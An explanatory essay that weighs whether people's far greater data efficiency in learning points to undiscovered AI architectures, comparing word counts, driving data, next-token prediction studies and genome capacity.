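# Does the brain's learning efficiency show that much better AI architectures remain to be found?

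## The argument from the brain and the terms it needs

People learn from far less data than artificial intelligence (AI) systems do. Children pick up a language from the speech around them, teenagers learn to drive in a few dozen hours of practice, and adults work out an unfamiliar video game in minutes, all with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. Companies train AI systems in data centres on a large part of the text on the internet, or on records of many millions of miles of driving. Some researchers conclude that much better designs for learning machines remain to be found. Others think the comparison is unfair, or attribute the difference to causes that have little to do with design.

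The case for undiscovered designs is an existence proof, an argument that something is possible because an instance of it exists. Written out, it has four premises:

1. People reach general competence from much less data and energy than AI systems use.
2. What people are born with, what they sense and what they aim at do not explain the difference.
3. The difference therefore lies in the brain's design.
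4. Engineers can find that design and run it on the machines they have.

Premise 3 follows from the first two only if premise 2 covers every rival explanation, but premise 2 leaves out size and training methods. On current estimates, the brain has many more connections than the largest AI systems have adjustable numbers, and size alone may make a learner quicker. How developers train a system, such as how many times they go through the same data, may also matter.

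Measurements of the brain's energy use and counts of the words children hear and models read bear on premise 1. Premise 2 depends on how much a genome can specify, how well people play games that defy their expectations, how well language models learn from only as much text as a child gets, and how people learn when they grow up without sight or hearing. Premise 3 depends on how much engineers have gained from new architectures compared with larger models and longer training on fixed data. Premise 4 has the least support, which comes from attempts to copy the brain and estimates of how much computation it performs.

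### How a language model learns

A neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by an adjustable strength, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to other units. The adjustable strengths are the network's parameters. Their closest counterpart in the brain is the synapse, the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to another, because synapses also strengthen and weaken with experience. The match is loose, and nobody knows how many parameters one synapse is equivalent to.

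Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks that predict text. They process text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how far off the prediction was, and is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

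In training, a calculation called backpropagation works out how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss. The program then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch of text. This process, called gradient descent, is the network's learning rule, the procedure that changes connection strengths in response to experience. The objective is the quantity that training improves, here the accuracy of the predictions.

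Most language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which let the computation at each token use the tokens before it, and feedforward layers, which process each token separately. Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* likens the attention layers to a short-term memory for the immediate context, and the feedforward layers to a long-term memory for what the model learned in pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which it learns to predict text.

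Developers then usually add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This phase also takes a lot of practice. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that in one common method the model attempts each task hundreds to thousands of times, whereas a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice.

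A trained model can also learn a new task from its prompt, with no change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning, and it is much quicker than training. According to the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a few examples can teach a model a new notation or a programming team's conventions, often about as efficiently as they would teach a person. The model loses what it learned this way when the conversation ends.

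Learning in context also takes up a lot of memory. Patel's follow-up essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), gives figures for Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. The model uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for every token in its context. Its parameters, spread over the 15 trillion tokens of its training text, come to 0.075 bits per token, about 35 million times less. So the same model is a fast or a very slow learner depending on whether the test is of its prompt or of its training, and anyone making a claim about "how much data AI needs" has to specify which.

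### Efficiency in data, computation and energy

Sample efficiency, or data efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Researchers often express a gain in sample efficiency as a data-efficiency multiplier, which is how many times more data a stated baseline method would need to match the result. Compute efficiency is how few arithmetic operations the learner needs, and energy efficiency is how little energy those operations take.

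The same program can rate very differently on these three measures. Patel writes that if EfficientZero, a program that plays Atari video games, and a person each had two hours with a game new to them, the program would probably beat the human novice. But it plays through dozens of simulated steps for each step in the real game, so it is very efficient in its use of real play time and very inefficient in its use of arithmetic operations. Moving it to a chip that needed a tenth of the energy per operation would raise its energy efficiency tenfold without changing the other two measures.

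Premise 1 covers both data and energy, but they may need separate explanations. Nerve cells could use little energy for physical reasons unrelated to how the brain learns. A method may also save data by using more computation, as EfficientZero does. The gap in data is therefore not enough to show that learning how the brain works would make AI cheaper, because a method that closed the gap could make training more expensive.

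### Byrnes and Patel

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, puts the argument in terms of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He regards the cortex as a nearly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and that nobody has yet worked out. Dozens of theories describe what its six or so layers of cells do, and they contradict one another. He reasons that a correct and complete theory would let someone write a simulation that could see, talk, reason and run a company, but existing simulations are toys. He concludes that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" remains undiscovered and that language models do not have it.

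Byrnes's evidence is mostly about the range of things a brain can learn to do. People invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without anyone running a research project first. Byrnes thinks language models, by contrast, get almost all their power from imitating human text. The children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language grew up with no grammatical language around them, but he argues that a language model trained on data without grammatical language would not start to produce it.

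Byrnes concludes from this that the relation between computation and performance that engineers know from present models would no longer apply under a different learning algorithm, just as it already differs between transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train a system of human ability, though he does not defend the figure in that essay.

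The brain establishes that some physical process can do what people do, but it is weaker evidence that the process is simple. The cortex might be hard to understand because it uses one elegant trick that nobody has spotted, or because it uses many small ones, and the disagreement among theories is consistent with both.

In his June 2026 essay, Patel treats sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence. He contends that AI companies have made little clear progress on it in recent years and have mainly added more and better data. He estimates that leading models need close to a million times more data than people do to learn language. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's sixteen years of physical experience, Patel estimates that self-driving companies have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times more data.

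He then answers two common replies. He argues that evolution did not do the brain's pretraining, because the genome is too small to hold the parameters of a trained model. He also argues that the senses do not supply the missing data, because blind and deaf people are as generally intelligent as anyone else.

The remaining reply is that the brain simply has more parameters. Patel answers it with a scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's error, or loss, falls as its size, data or compute grows. In the best-known formula, from a 2022 paper nicknamed Chinchilla, size and data contribute separate terms to the loss, so making a model infinitely large would remove the size term but leave the data term unchanged. Patel calculates that, starting from the most efficient mix of size and data, this would cut the data needed to reach the same loss by only about a factor of ten. He infers that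 people are "on a different scaling curve".

The calculation is correct for the formula, but the formula describes one family of models trained in one way. Training the same transformer differently, with more passes over the text or stronger safeguards against memorizing it, could produce a different curve without changing the architecture. Patel's figure is therefore good evidence that making models bigger is not enough, but it is little evidence about what explains the rest of the difference.

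Patel's further point is harder to answer. If pretraining really is the model's substitute for evolution and childhood, a pretrained model should learn new skills with as little teaching as an educated adult needs. Yet companies still pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill, while an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. In-context learning weakens the point somewhat, since a model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once. But that skill lasts only for the session, and Patel is asking about skills that persist.

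### The case that the comparison is unfair

Critics reject premise 2 because they think most of the gap comes from comparing unlike things. A learner driver has spent sixteen years or more seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do, whereas the network starts from random parameters. A child hears words while looking at the things they name, but a text-only model has to learn their meaning from other text. The network that steers a car has to fit on the car's computer, so it is far smaller than a brain.

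The critics point to known engineering methods for closing whatever gap remains after these corrections. A system can practise inside a world model (a learned simulator of its environment), replay old experience, or train on extra text that another model has generated from the original. Most of these methods reduce the data needed but require more computation. On this view, the brain's data efficiency gives no reason to expect a design that needs little data and little computation, or to think that present methods lack a major ingredient.

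Byrnes has replied that this misses his argument. He agrees that thirty hours of lessons and a car company's entire data collection are not comparable. For a fair comparison, he would give any existing general-purpose learning algorithm the equivalent of eighteen years of videos, books and virtual worlds, and then thirty hours in a real car. He says no existing algorithm would come out driving like a person, and that if one could, the companies would have taken that much easier route. Neither side has run the experiment, but one critic puts the odds at roughly 60 percent that a greatly enlarged version of a known game-playing program could succeed with about two years of varied driving. Such a program would need over a thousand times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla.

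Byrnes believes that the brain is much more sample-efficient than present networks, but he says his low estimate of the computing power that human-level AI will require comes mainly from trying to work out what the brain computes and how much it computes. His original essay also indicates this. Most of his case would therefore stand even if critics explained away the whole difference in how much data brains and networks need, and a large difference that survived every correction would only modestly support his estimate. Patel's case is more vulnerable to such criticism because it rests almost entirely on that difference.

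### What counts as architecture

In the narrow sense, a network's architecture is its fixed wiring plan before any learning: which units exist, how they connect and what each computes. Examples are the layers of the cortex and the arrangement of attention and feedforward layers in a transformer. In the broad sense, it also includes the learning rule and the objective. Here, "architecture" without a qualifier has the narrow sense.

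People who debate the brain's advantage often mean different things by its "design", and the answer to the question depends on which meaning they use. Byrnes's claim is about a learning algorithm, so it concerns architecture in the broad sense. The wiring of the cortex may well be part of that algorithm, but his argument would still hold if the decisive discovery were a new learning rule on ordinary wiring.

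Patel leans further away from wiring as the explanation. In the June essay, he suggests that what evolution found may have been the right loss functions and hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each learning step). In the follow-up, he considers what stops models from learning on the job, that is, from turning the experience of one session into lasting changes to their parameters. The bottleneck there doesn't seem to him to be architecture, and he thinks it may be the loss function. Someone who accepted everything Patel says about the size of the gap could therefore answer "probably not" to the question about wiring and "yes" to the broader one.

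The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026), doubts even the broad version. Gwern calls the idea that biological neurons have some near-perfect design "architecture magic", and first considers whether the learning rule could be the source of it. Researchers have proposed many rules that real neurons could follow, starting with the psychologist Donald Hebb in 1949. By Gwern's account, all of them perform worse than backpropagation or at best about as well. Gwern suggests instead that the brain is an enormously oversized network that learns in large steps from a small amount of varied, heavily filtered data. The difference would then lie in size and in the training recipe, meaning everything that developers choose about training apart from architecture and data. This proposal is speculative, and the essay says that testing it would require training models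 of several trillion parameters for relatively few steps. The failure to find a better learning rule is also weak evidence that none exists unless the search has been thorough.

Some features of the brain are hard to classify as either wiring or learning rule. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores new memories quickly and in largely separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes its connections gradually, more like an artificial network. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, links language models' inability to keep learning after training to their lack of anything like a hippocampus. Adding one would change both the wiring, because it would be a new component, and the learning rule, because that component would have a faster rule than the rest of the model.

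Researchers at Google have built a theory on this overlap. In their Nested Learning framework, as *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains it, the architecture and the procedure that trains it are both sets of optimization problems, one inside another, that update at different rates. In a standard transformer in use, attention adapts to every new token, while the feedforward layers never change. The researchers' design, Hope, adds blocks that update at speeds in between. Its largest version trained from scratch had 1.3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model in 2026, so it is unknown whether the gains hold at full size. Hope changes the wiring and the learning rule together, so a good result cannot be credited to either alone. A clean test of the narrow claim would change only the wiring and keep the learning rule, objective, data and training recipe the same.

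## How much data people and models learn from

Patel's nearly million-fold gap in language is the number of tokens in a training corpus divided by the number of words a person encounters while growing up. Both numbers are estimates, and reasonable choices for each can change the ratio by a factor of almost a hundred.

### Counting words

The best direct counts of the words children hear come from wearable recorders. The LENA Foundation recorded 329 children between two months and four years old for whole days, and its software estimated how many words the adults around them spoke. In *The LENA Natural Language Study*, Gilkerson and Richards (2008) averaged 2,682 twelve-hour recordings and found an average of 12,297 adult words a day, which is about 1,000 an hour or 4.5 million a year. Families differed a lot, with a standard deviation of 6,462 words a day. The parents had all answered an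 advertisement, and the least educated were probably underrepresented, so the true average could be somewhat lower.

Gilkerson and Richards (2017) analyzed a larger set of 3,213 recordings in *Mapping the Early Language Environment Using All-Day Recordings and Automated Analysis* and found that the number of adult words does not depend on age after early infancy. Multiplying the yearly figure by the number of years is therefore reasonable, at least up to age four. Extending it to age eighteen is a guess, because none of these children were old enough for school, but it gives about 80 million words. The total is 38 million for a family one standard deviation below the average and 123 million for a family one standard deviation above it.

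The psychologist Michael Frank gives a wider range in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023). He takes a million words a month as a soft upper limit on the speech around a child, which makes 60 million words by age five and 200 million by twenty. Someone who reads two or three books a week adds about ten million words a year and could reach 400 million by twenty. A child in a home with little talk may hear 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by five and 30 million by twenty. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes 2,000 words an hour, heard or read, which is twice the rate the LENA recorders picked up, and gets about 200 million by adulthood.

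Many companies keep the size of their models' training data secret, but some developers of open models publish it. The critic whose essay Byrnes answered lists 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, all models from 2024 and 2025. Patel estimates between tens and hundreds of trillions of tokens for the leading models of 2026.

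The table shows three of these corpus sizes divided by each of four estimates of how many words a person learns from, counting each token as three quarters of a word.

| Person | Tokens heard or read | Ratio for 15 trillion | Ratio for 40 trillion | Ratio for 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little talk at home, no reading, age 20 (Frank's lower limit) | 40 million | 375,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,500,000 |
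| Average home, speech only, age 18 (from Gilkerson and Richards) | 108 million | 140,000 | 370,000 | 930,000 |
| 2,000 words an hour to adulthood (Patel's assumption) | 267 million | 56,000 | 150,000 | 375,000 |
| Keen reader, age 20 (Frank's upper limit) | 533 million | 28,000 | 75,000 | 190,000 |

Patel's "close to a million fold" is thus near the top of the range. Given his own figure for people, a model would have to train on well over 200 trillion tokens to reach that ratio. A ratio of around 100,000 is easier to defend. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives a similar range, from ten thousand to a million, based on 10 to 100 million words for young children and one to ten trillion for models.

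The ratio has also grown quickly. Frank's estimate of three to five orders of magnitude used GPT-3, with 500 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, with about a trillion. A popular version of the comparison is already out of date. According to LuCiD's *New Research Shows Why Toddlers Still Beat AI at Learning Language*, an announcement from a research centre on child language, a person learning at ChatGPT's pace would need 92,000 years. At LENA's average of 4.5 million words a year, that is about 410 billion words, close to the size of GPT-3's corpus in 2020. The same calculation for Llama 4 Scout gives nearly seven million years. The ratio grew because developers had more text and computing power and used both, not because models became worse learners. It therefore reflects how much data developers chose to use, which may be much more than a model needs for any particular skill.

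### Driving and StarCraft

The driving comparison has the same weakness. A teenager who practices for 20 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour drives 600 miles. The critic cites about 200 million autonomous miles on public roads for Waymo, the robotaxi company, and 10 billion miles that Tesla's customers have driven with its supervised self-driving software. Those are about 330,000 and 17 million times the teenager's practice.

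The ratios are much smaller if the teenager's earlier life also counts. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. At the same average speed, Waymo's miles come to 6.7 million hours, or 70 times as many, and Tesla's to 330 million hours, or 3,600 times as many. Patel's estimate of three to four orders of magnitude therefore fits Tesla but not Waymo, unless one adds the billions of miles that Waymo's software has driven in simulation. Waymo has the smaller mileage even though its cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, while Tesla's supervised system needs an attentive driver. Total mileage is a poor guide to how much driving data a system needs, and neither company has to train on every mile its cars cover. The networks in the cars are also small, which probably increases the amount of data they need.

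An older example comes from StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies and fight in real time. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, in 2019. It first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded human games of about ten minutes each, or roughly 18 years of play, and then played against copies of itself. The critic calculates that this second stage amounted to about 13,300 years of play, based on the published training speed. Each of 12 set-ups generated about 25,000 new game steps a second for 44 days, and each step covered 0.37 seconds of game time. A person can become competitive in well under a year.

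This makes the ratio more than 13,000 if games against copies count as data, and only about 20 if just the human games do. Byrnes argues for counting everything. He gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind board-game program that trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if follow-up work had proved that the program needed only a hundred games with the real rules and could have imagined the rest, he would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how such systems learn. That seems right for a comparison with human learning, since people don't play millions of games in their heads either. However, AlphaStar is weak evidence about current methods. It is seven years old, and "competitive" is a much lower standard than Grandmaster.

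### Which learning to compare with which

These ratios also depend on when we start counting each learner's data. The headline figure compares a person's lifetime with a model's training from scratch, and for language it shows the model using between 10,000 and a million times as much data. Frank and Patel both start from this comparison. Its weakness is that the model starts with random parameters, while the person starts with a brain shaped by evolution.

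Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, thinks pretraining makes up for this difference. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that animals are born with a huge amount built in. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, and he does not think it can have learned this by trial and error. AI developers cannot rerun evolution, but pretraining, which Karpathy calls "crappy evolution", also gives a network knowledge and ability to start from, by training it to imitate documents from the internet.

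On that view, a person's lifetime corresponds only to what a model learns after pretraining, either from its prompt or from further training on particular tasks (fine-tuning). The ratio then depends on the method. It is about one when a programmer and a model both read one manual and start work, but in the hundreds or thousands for reinforcement learning, where the model attempts each task many times. The critic similarly compares a teenager's driving lessons to fine-tuning after two decades of pretraining. But the critic counts childhood as part of pretraining, while Karpathy counts only evolution, so the two comparisons leave different amounts of human experience to explain.

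The comparison most favourable to models adds evolution to human experience and compares the total with all of a model's training. The critic describes hundreds of millions of years of selection, with each animal's life as one trial. Even 100 million years along a single line of descent would equal five million twenty-year lifetimes. That exceeds the headline ratio for language, so people would be the less efficient learners by raw experience.

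Almost none of that experience reaches a newborn, though. Patel also raised the small size of the genome in the interview. He thinks evolution found the algorithm that learns during a lifetime, whereas pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy largely agreed, speaking of a "miraculous compression" and saying the genome must encode learning algorithms that take over after birth. Years of evolution are therefore not comparable with tokens of text, and this way of counting gives no usable ratio until someone establishes how much useful information the genome carries.

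Karpathy kept part of the comparison. He thinks that during pretraining a model learns facts and, separately, forms internal circuits for general abilities such as in-context learning. He would like to keep the circuits and remove much of the factual knowledge, because he suspects that models rely too heavily on remembered facts. If he is right, some of the trillions of tokens teach knowledge that neither evolution nor childhood gives anyone, but he did not estimate what share.

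### What each new skill costs a pretrained model

Patel's strongest argument is that a pretrained model should need no more teaching to learn its next skill than an educated adult does. This holds even if Karpathy's analogy is right. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel cites the market for expert data as evidence that models need far more teaching. Companies such as Mercor and Surge recruit people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to draft market research. He says the trade earns billions of dollars a year.

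However, models can quickly learn a new notation or programming interface (the set of commands through which one program controls another) from a prompt. The critic cites such cases without giving success rates, but people who program with current models see them all the time. These cases are enough to refute the general claim that pretrained models always need much more data than people do to learn a new skill.

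These cases are easy, however, because a new interface resembles thousands of others in the training text, and its documentation contains nearly everything a user needs. A good securities filing, by contrast, depends on judgements that lawyers seldom write down, so a model could not learn to write one from any single document. Most of Patel's examples are like the filing, and they also require the model to keep its new skills after the session ends.

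His market evidence also has a gap. As he explains in his own essay, companies can train models very inefficiently because what a model learns once serves billions of sessions. A company in that position should keep buying examples as long as they improve reliability at all, well past the point where an employer would call a person competent. The amount companies spend therefore doesn't show how little data would be enough. It does show that models need more examples than people do, since nobody would pay hundreds of experts if a handful of examples in a prompt produced dependable work, but it doesn't show how many more.

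Counting the repeated attempts in reinforcement learning comes closer to giving a number for how much data a model learns from. The model generates these attempts itself, which takes computation and some way of scoring the answers but no further human examples. As with AlphaStar, it is an open question how far they count as data.

Robotics is harder for the critics to explain. A person learns to steer an unfamiliar robot in a few hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, and Patel writes that this is still not enough for complex, open-ended tasks. The ratio is around a million to one, and putting a manual in the prompt does not remove the gap. But pretraining on text is a poor substitute for a childhood spent handling objects, so the robot's controller is much closer to a beginner than a language model is when it learns a new programming tool.

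A direct test would be to give a pretrained model and an educated adult the same unfamiliar material, score both that day, and score them again a month later without access to the material. Patel's claim is about the score a month later, while the critic's examples are about the same-day score.

### Models learn a different task

Another objection to the headline ratio is that children and language models learn different things. A child learns to understand and speak one or two languages, while a language model learns to predict all the text its developers can find, including legal contracts, football results, chemistry papers and code in dozens of programming languages. If the model becomes much better than people at this task, some of the extra data has given it skill that people don't have.

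*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with language models at predicting the next token in ordinary web pages. In an online game, players guessed the most likely next token in a random passage, seeing the right answer after each guess. Sixty people, some from the researchers' laboratory and some from a Facebook group, made 18,530 guesses for 30 dollars an hour and were right 29 percent of the time. GPT-3 scored 56 percent on the same collection of web pages, and even GPT-Neo-125M, a very small model with 125 million parameters, beat every player. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 percent.

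Part of the difference comes from the format. Tokens are often fragments of words, and the players had not studied how the models' software splits words. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were whole words, 62 percent of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell whether the fragments had handicapped people or whether the filter had removed rare names that models predict better. An earlier study they cite used a podcast transcript, which is closer to the language people grow up with. The margin there was much narrower, with fifty people together getting 28 percent and GPT-2 getting 36.

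Choosing the single likeliest token is also not quite what training rewards, since the loss depends on the probability given to the right one. The usual summary is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options among which the predictor is choosing, so lower is better. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the researchers estimated people's perplexity indirectly. They showed 54 participants a passage with two candidate tokens, one real and one that GPT-2 small had generated, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. All the probabilities must add up to one, so the probability a person gives the true token *y* follows from its ratios to the others:

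*h*(*y*) = 1 / Σₓ [*h*(*x*) / *h*(*y*)]

Here *h* is the person's probability and the sum runs over every token *x* in the vocabulary. Most of the sum comes from a few likely tokens, so a small sample of them, properly weighted, is enough to estimate it. Based on 1,640 comparisons on 120 passages, people's estimated perplexity was higher than that of GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters.

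This second result is less reliable than the first. Some players found the scoring hard to follow, the answer form had only eleven levels between 1 and 99 percent, and people are generally bad at giving well-calibrated probabilities. A high perplexity could partly reflect trouble with numbers rather than with language. The guessing game has none of these problems, and a very small model beat people there too.

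The experiments show that models are better than people at next-token prediction, the task that takes up most of their training, but not that they are better at language in general. GPT-2 wrote much less coherent text than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that this is consistent with its being better at prediction, because a writer has to find only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better because they store more general knowledge, and that a good predictor may still plan badly. The first of these caveats supports the reply that people and models learn for different objectives, since models need some of their extra data to learn facts about so many subjects.

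Language models have more to learn than a child does, but Frank's 2023 article suggests that this explains only part of why they need so much more text. He writes that models trained on human amounts of language produced, at best, incoherent autocompletion and could not learn new tasks from a prompt. Adults pass most of the tests that people set for language models after encountering far less text. How much of the difference remains unexplained depends on the skill being compared.

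### Ratios at equal skill

Frank also warns that researchers seldom test children and models on the same things. Models get complex reasoning problems, while children get simple tasks with a lot of help from the experimenter. When the tests can be roughly matched, the ratio of the model's training data to the child's varies enormously.

The gap in data between people and models is fairly small for next-word prediction. GPT-Neo-125M trained on the Pile, a collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, or some 200 billion tokens at four characters each. An adult who has met 200 to 400 million words has had about 400 to 750 times less. The model beat everyone who played a next-word prediction game, so a model should need less text than this just to match them. However, the players had not trained for the game in the way the model had, so the figure makes the model look slightly more data-efficient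 than it is.

Models may need only about as much data as children do to learn early vocabulary. *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026), a November article on the Russian science site N + 1, reports that a network trained on audio recordings of a thousand days of infants' language environment gained vocabulary at the same pace as children. A thousand days at LENA's average rate is about 12 million words.

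Feng and colleagues trained small models on transcripts from cameras that children aged six months to three years wore at home. One test asks a model to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, so guessing scores 50 percent. A version of GPT-2 scored 55 percent on average when trained on one family's transcripts and 67 percent when trained on all twenty families' transcripts, but its score on basic knowledge of the world stayed at 50 percent throughout. The combined transcripts held only 2.8 million tokens, well under a year of speech at LENA's average. The models therefore had less language than a three-year-old has heard, so their low scores do not yet show that they learn more slowly than children. Models trained on 100 million words are a better test.

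The ratio is largest for the general ability to learn a new task from instructions. Frank points out that even a child who has heard very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. By age five, such a child has heard about 6 million words, and a child in a talkative home up to 60 million. GPT-3 was among the first models to learn new tasks reliably from a few examples in the prompt, and its training data contained 500 billion tokens. If that counts as the same ability, the model needed 6,000 to 60,000 times as much language as the child. This is an upper estimate, because GPT-3 learned much else from the same text and its developers were not trying to use as little as possible.

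## What evolution can have put in the genome

Evolution can explain the gap in data only if each newborn inherits something useful, and almost all of that inheritance passes through the genome. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries at most two bits, which limits the genome to about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. That information has to cover the whole body, and only a fraction of it concerns the brain.

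### What fits in 775 megabytes

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compares the genome's capacity with the length of a full list of the brain's connections. The brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells with more than 1,000 synapses each, so at least 10¹⁴ in total. Specifying one target cell among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so the list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and the list leaves out the strength of each connection. *Lost in translation* uses a lower estimate of one bit per synapse, which is still 16,000 times the genome's capacity.

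People therefore cannot inherit a table of trained weights, because the genome is too small to hold one. This would be true even if the brain were no bigger than a language model. The 70 billion parameters of Llama 3 70B, at 16 bits each, take up 140 gigabytes, which is 180 times the size of the genome. Patel is right that evolution cannot have pretrained the brain in the sense of storing the trained weights.

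The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 nerve cells and about 7,000 synapses, so its genome has room to list them all. In larger animals the genome has to contain rules instead. A rule such as "connect each cell to its four nearest neighbours" can wire up a grid of any size. Other rules use matching molecular markers on the surfaces of cells to connect one type of cell to another. A genome can also specify the types of cell, how synapses change with experience, and which signals count as rewards. It can even supply starting weights if a short rule can generate them, since the calculation excludes only arbitrary weights.

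A genome of 775 megabytes has plenty of room for a program, as opposed to a table. The code that defines and trains a language model takes up a tiny fraction of that. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that the brain's algorithm must be simple enough to fit in a rather small genome, but a complex design hundreds of megabytes long would fit too. He also observes that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, which puts a tighter limit on whatever is special to humans. Zador finds no evidence that the human brain uses any basic principle that a mouse's brain lacks. Evolution has had no time to prepare people for driving or programming, so any inherited help with those has to be general.

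### Behaviour that animals do not learn

Zador thinks most animal behaviour is not learned. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider can hunt from the start. Deer mice provide the clearest evidence. Closely related species dig burrows with tunnels of different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

He also explains why evolution would favour this. Suppose two species perform equally well as adults, but one starts at 98 percent of that level at birth, while the other starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up. The first will displace the second, because more of its young survive and its generations are shorter. Learning is worth the delay when the environment changes within a lifetime, or when it leads to better adult performance.

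Inheritance and learning often work together. A rat's hippocampus has cells that become active when the animal is in a particular place, and they form a map the first time a pup explores outside the nest. The tendency to make maps is innate, but the rat has to learn each map. Zador suggests that the language areas of the human cortex may be a similar scaffold that lets a child quickly learn the words and grammar of any language. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* attributes much of language models' need for text to the lack of such an inheritance.

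The animal examples are convincing, but they involve skills the animals' ancestors needed for millions of years. The puzzle is how people learn newer skills, such as board games, programming languages and driving. Zador himself points out that humans spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. His evidence is therefore strongest for the species and skills that matter least to the comparison with AI. Language is the most promising exception, but he doesn't estimate how many fewer words a child needs to hear because of the innate scaffold.

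### Generating a large network from a small one

If the genome cannot list the brain's connections, a short set of rules has to produce circuits that work before any learning. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether this is possible in artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024).

They used a large network to do the task and a small one, standing in for the genome, to generate the large one's weights. Each unit in the large network had a binary label, ten digits long in the simplest experiment. The small network took the labels of two units as input and output the weight between them. Running it on every pair of units produced all the large network's weights.

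Training alternated between the two networks. The large network started with random weights and trained briefly on the task. The small network then learned to reproduce the resulting weights, and its imperfect copy became the large network's next starting point. In the simplest experiment the researchers repeated this 500 times. The small network had too few parameters to memorize the weights, so it could only capture regularities in them, and the repetition pushed the large network towards weights that were both regular and useful.

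The table gives the large network's performance as generated by the small one, before any further training. Compression is the number of parameters in the large network divided by the number in the small one. Guessing would score 10 percent on both image tasks.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Score before training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
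| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | 3.3 million | about 3,500 times | close to the trained score | – |

So a few hundred or a few thousand numbers can encode real skill. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digits task, the score fell to chance, which shows that the small network had done more than find a good overall distribution of weights.

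But Shuvaev and colleagues found that a better start did not make the network learn faster on the photographs. Its progress followed an ordinary network's learning curve with the early part missing. Results on new tasks were mixed. A network generated for digits was slightly slower to learn to recognize clothing than one with random weights, as if it had to unlearn digits first. A network generated for photographs learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the data, compared with about 20 from random weights. Copying all of the original weights worked just as well, so the small network had preserved what was useful for the new task in 1/92 of the space.

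Compression did better than copying in a few cases. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50 percent accuracy on house numbers after 3.2 passes through the data, and the direct copy after 4.8. They also trained a simulated cheetah to run. With compression it ran normally and adapted faster when they raised gravity by half, whereas without compression it often found odd solutions such as sliding on its back. A limit on size can evidently favour general solutions, at least in small networks.

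The brain would need far more compression than this, by a factor of 16,000 to 600,000 on the estimates above. That may be achievable, because the smallest possible generating network grows only with the logarithm of the number of units, but nobody has shown that useful skills would survive that much compression. The method also copies learned weights back into the genome, which animals cannot do.

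In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) trained each network in a population for a while and then scored it, but passed on to its offspring the weights it had before training, with small random changes. Selection therefore favoured starting weights from which a network could learn well. One task was to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. A network with random starting weights took an average of 1,597 passes through the data to reach the target. After 4,000 generations of selection, the average had fallen to 148.

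Before training, the evolved networks were no better than random ones. In a second task, balancing a pole on a moving platform, they lasted about five time steps out of 1,000, while random ones lasted about seven. Shuvaev and colleagues got almost the opposite result, with networks that had the skill from the start but learned no faster.

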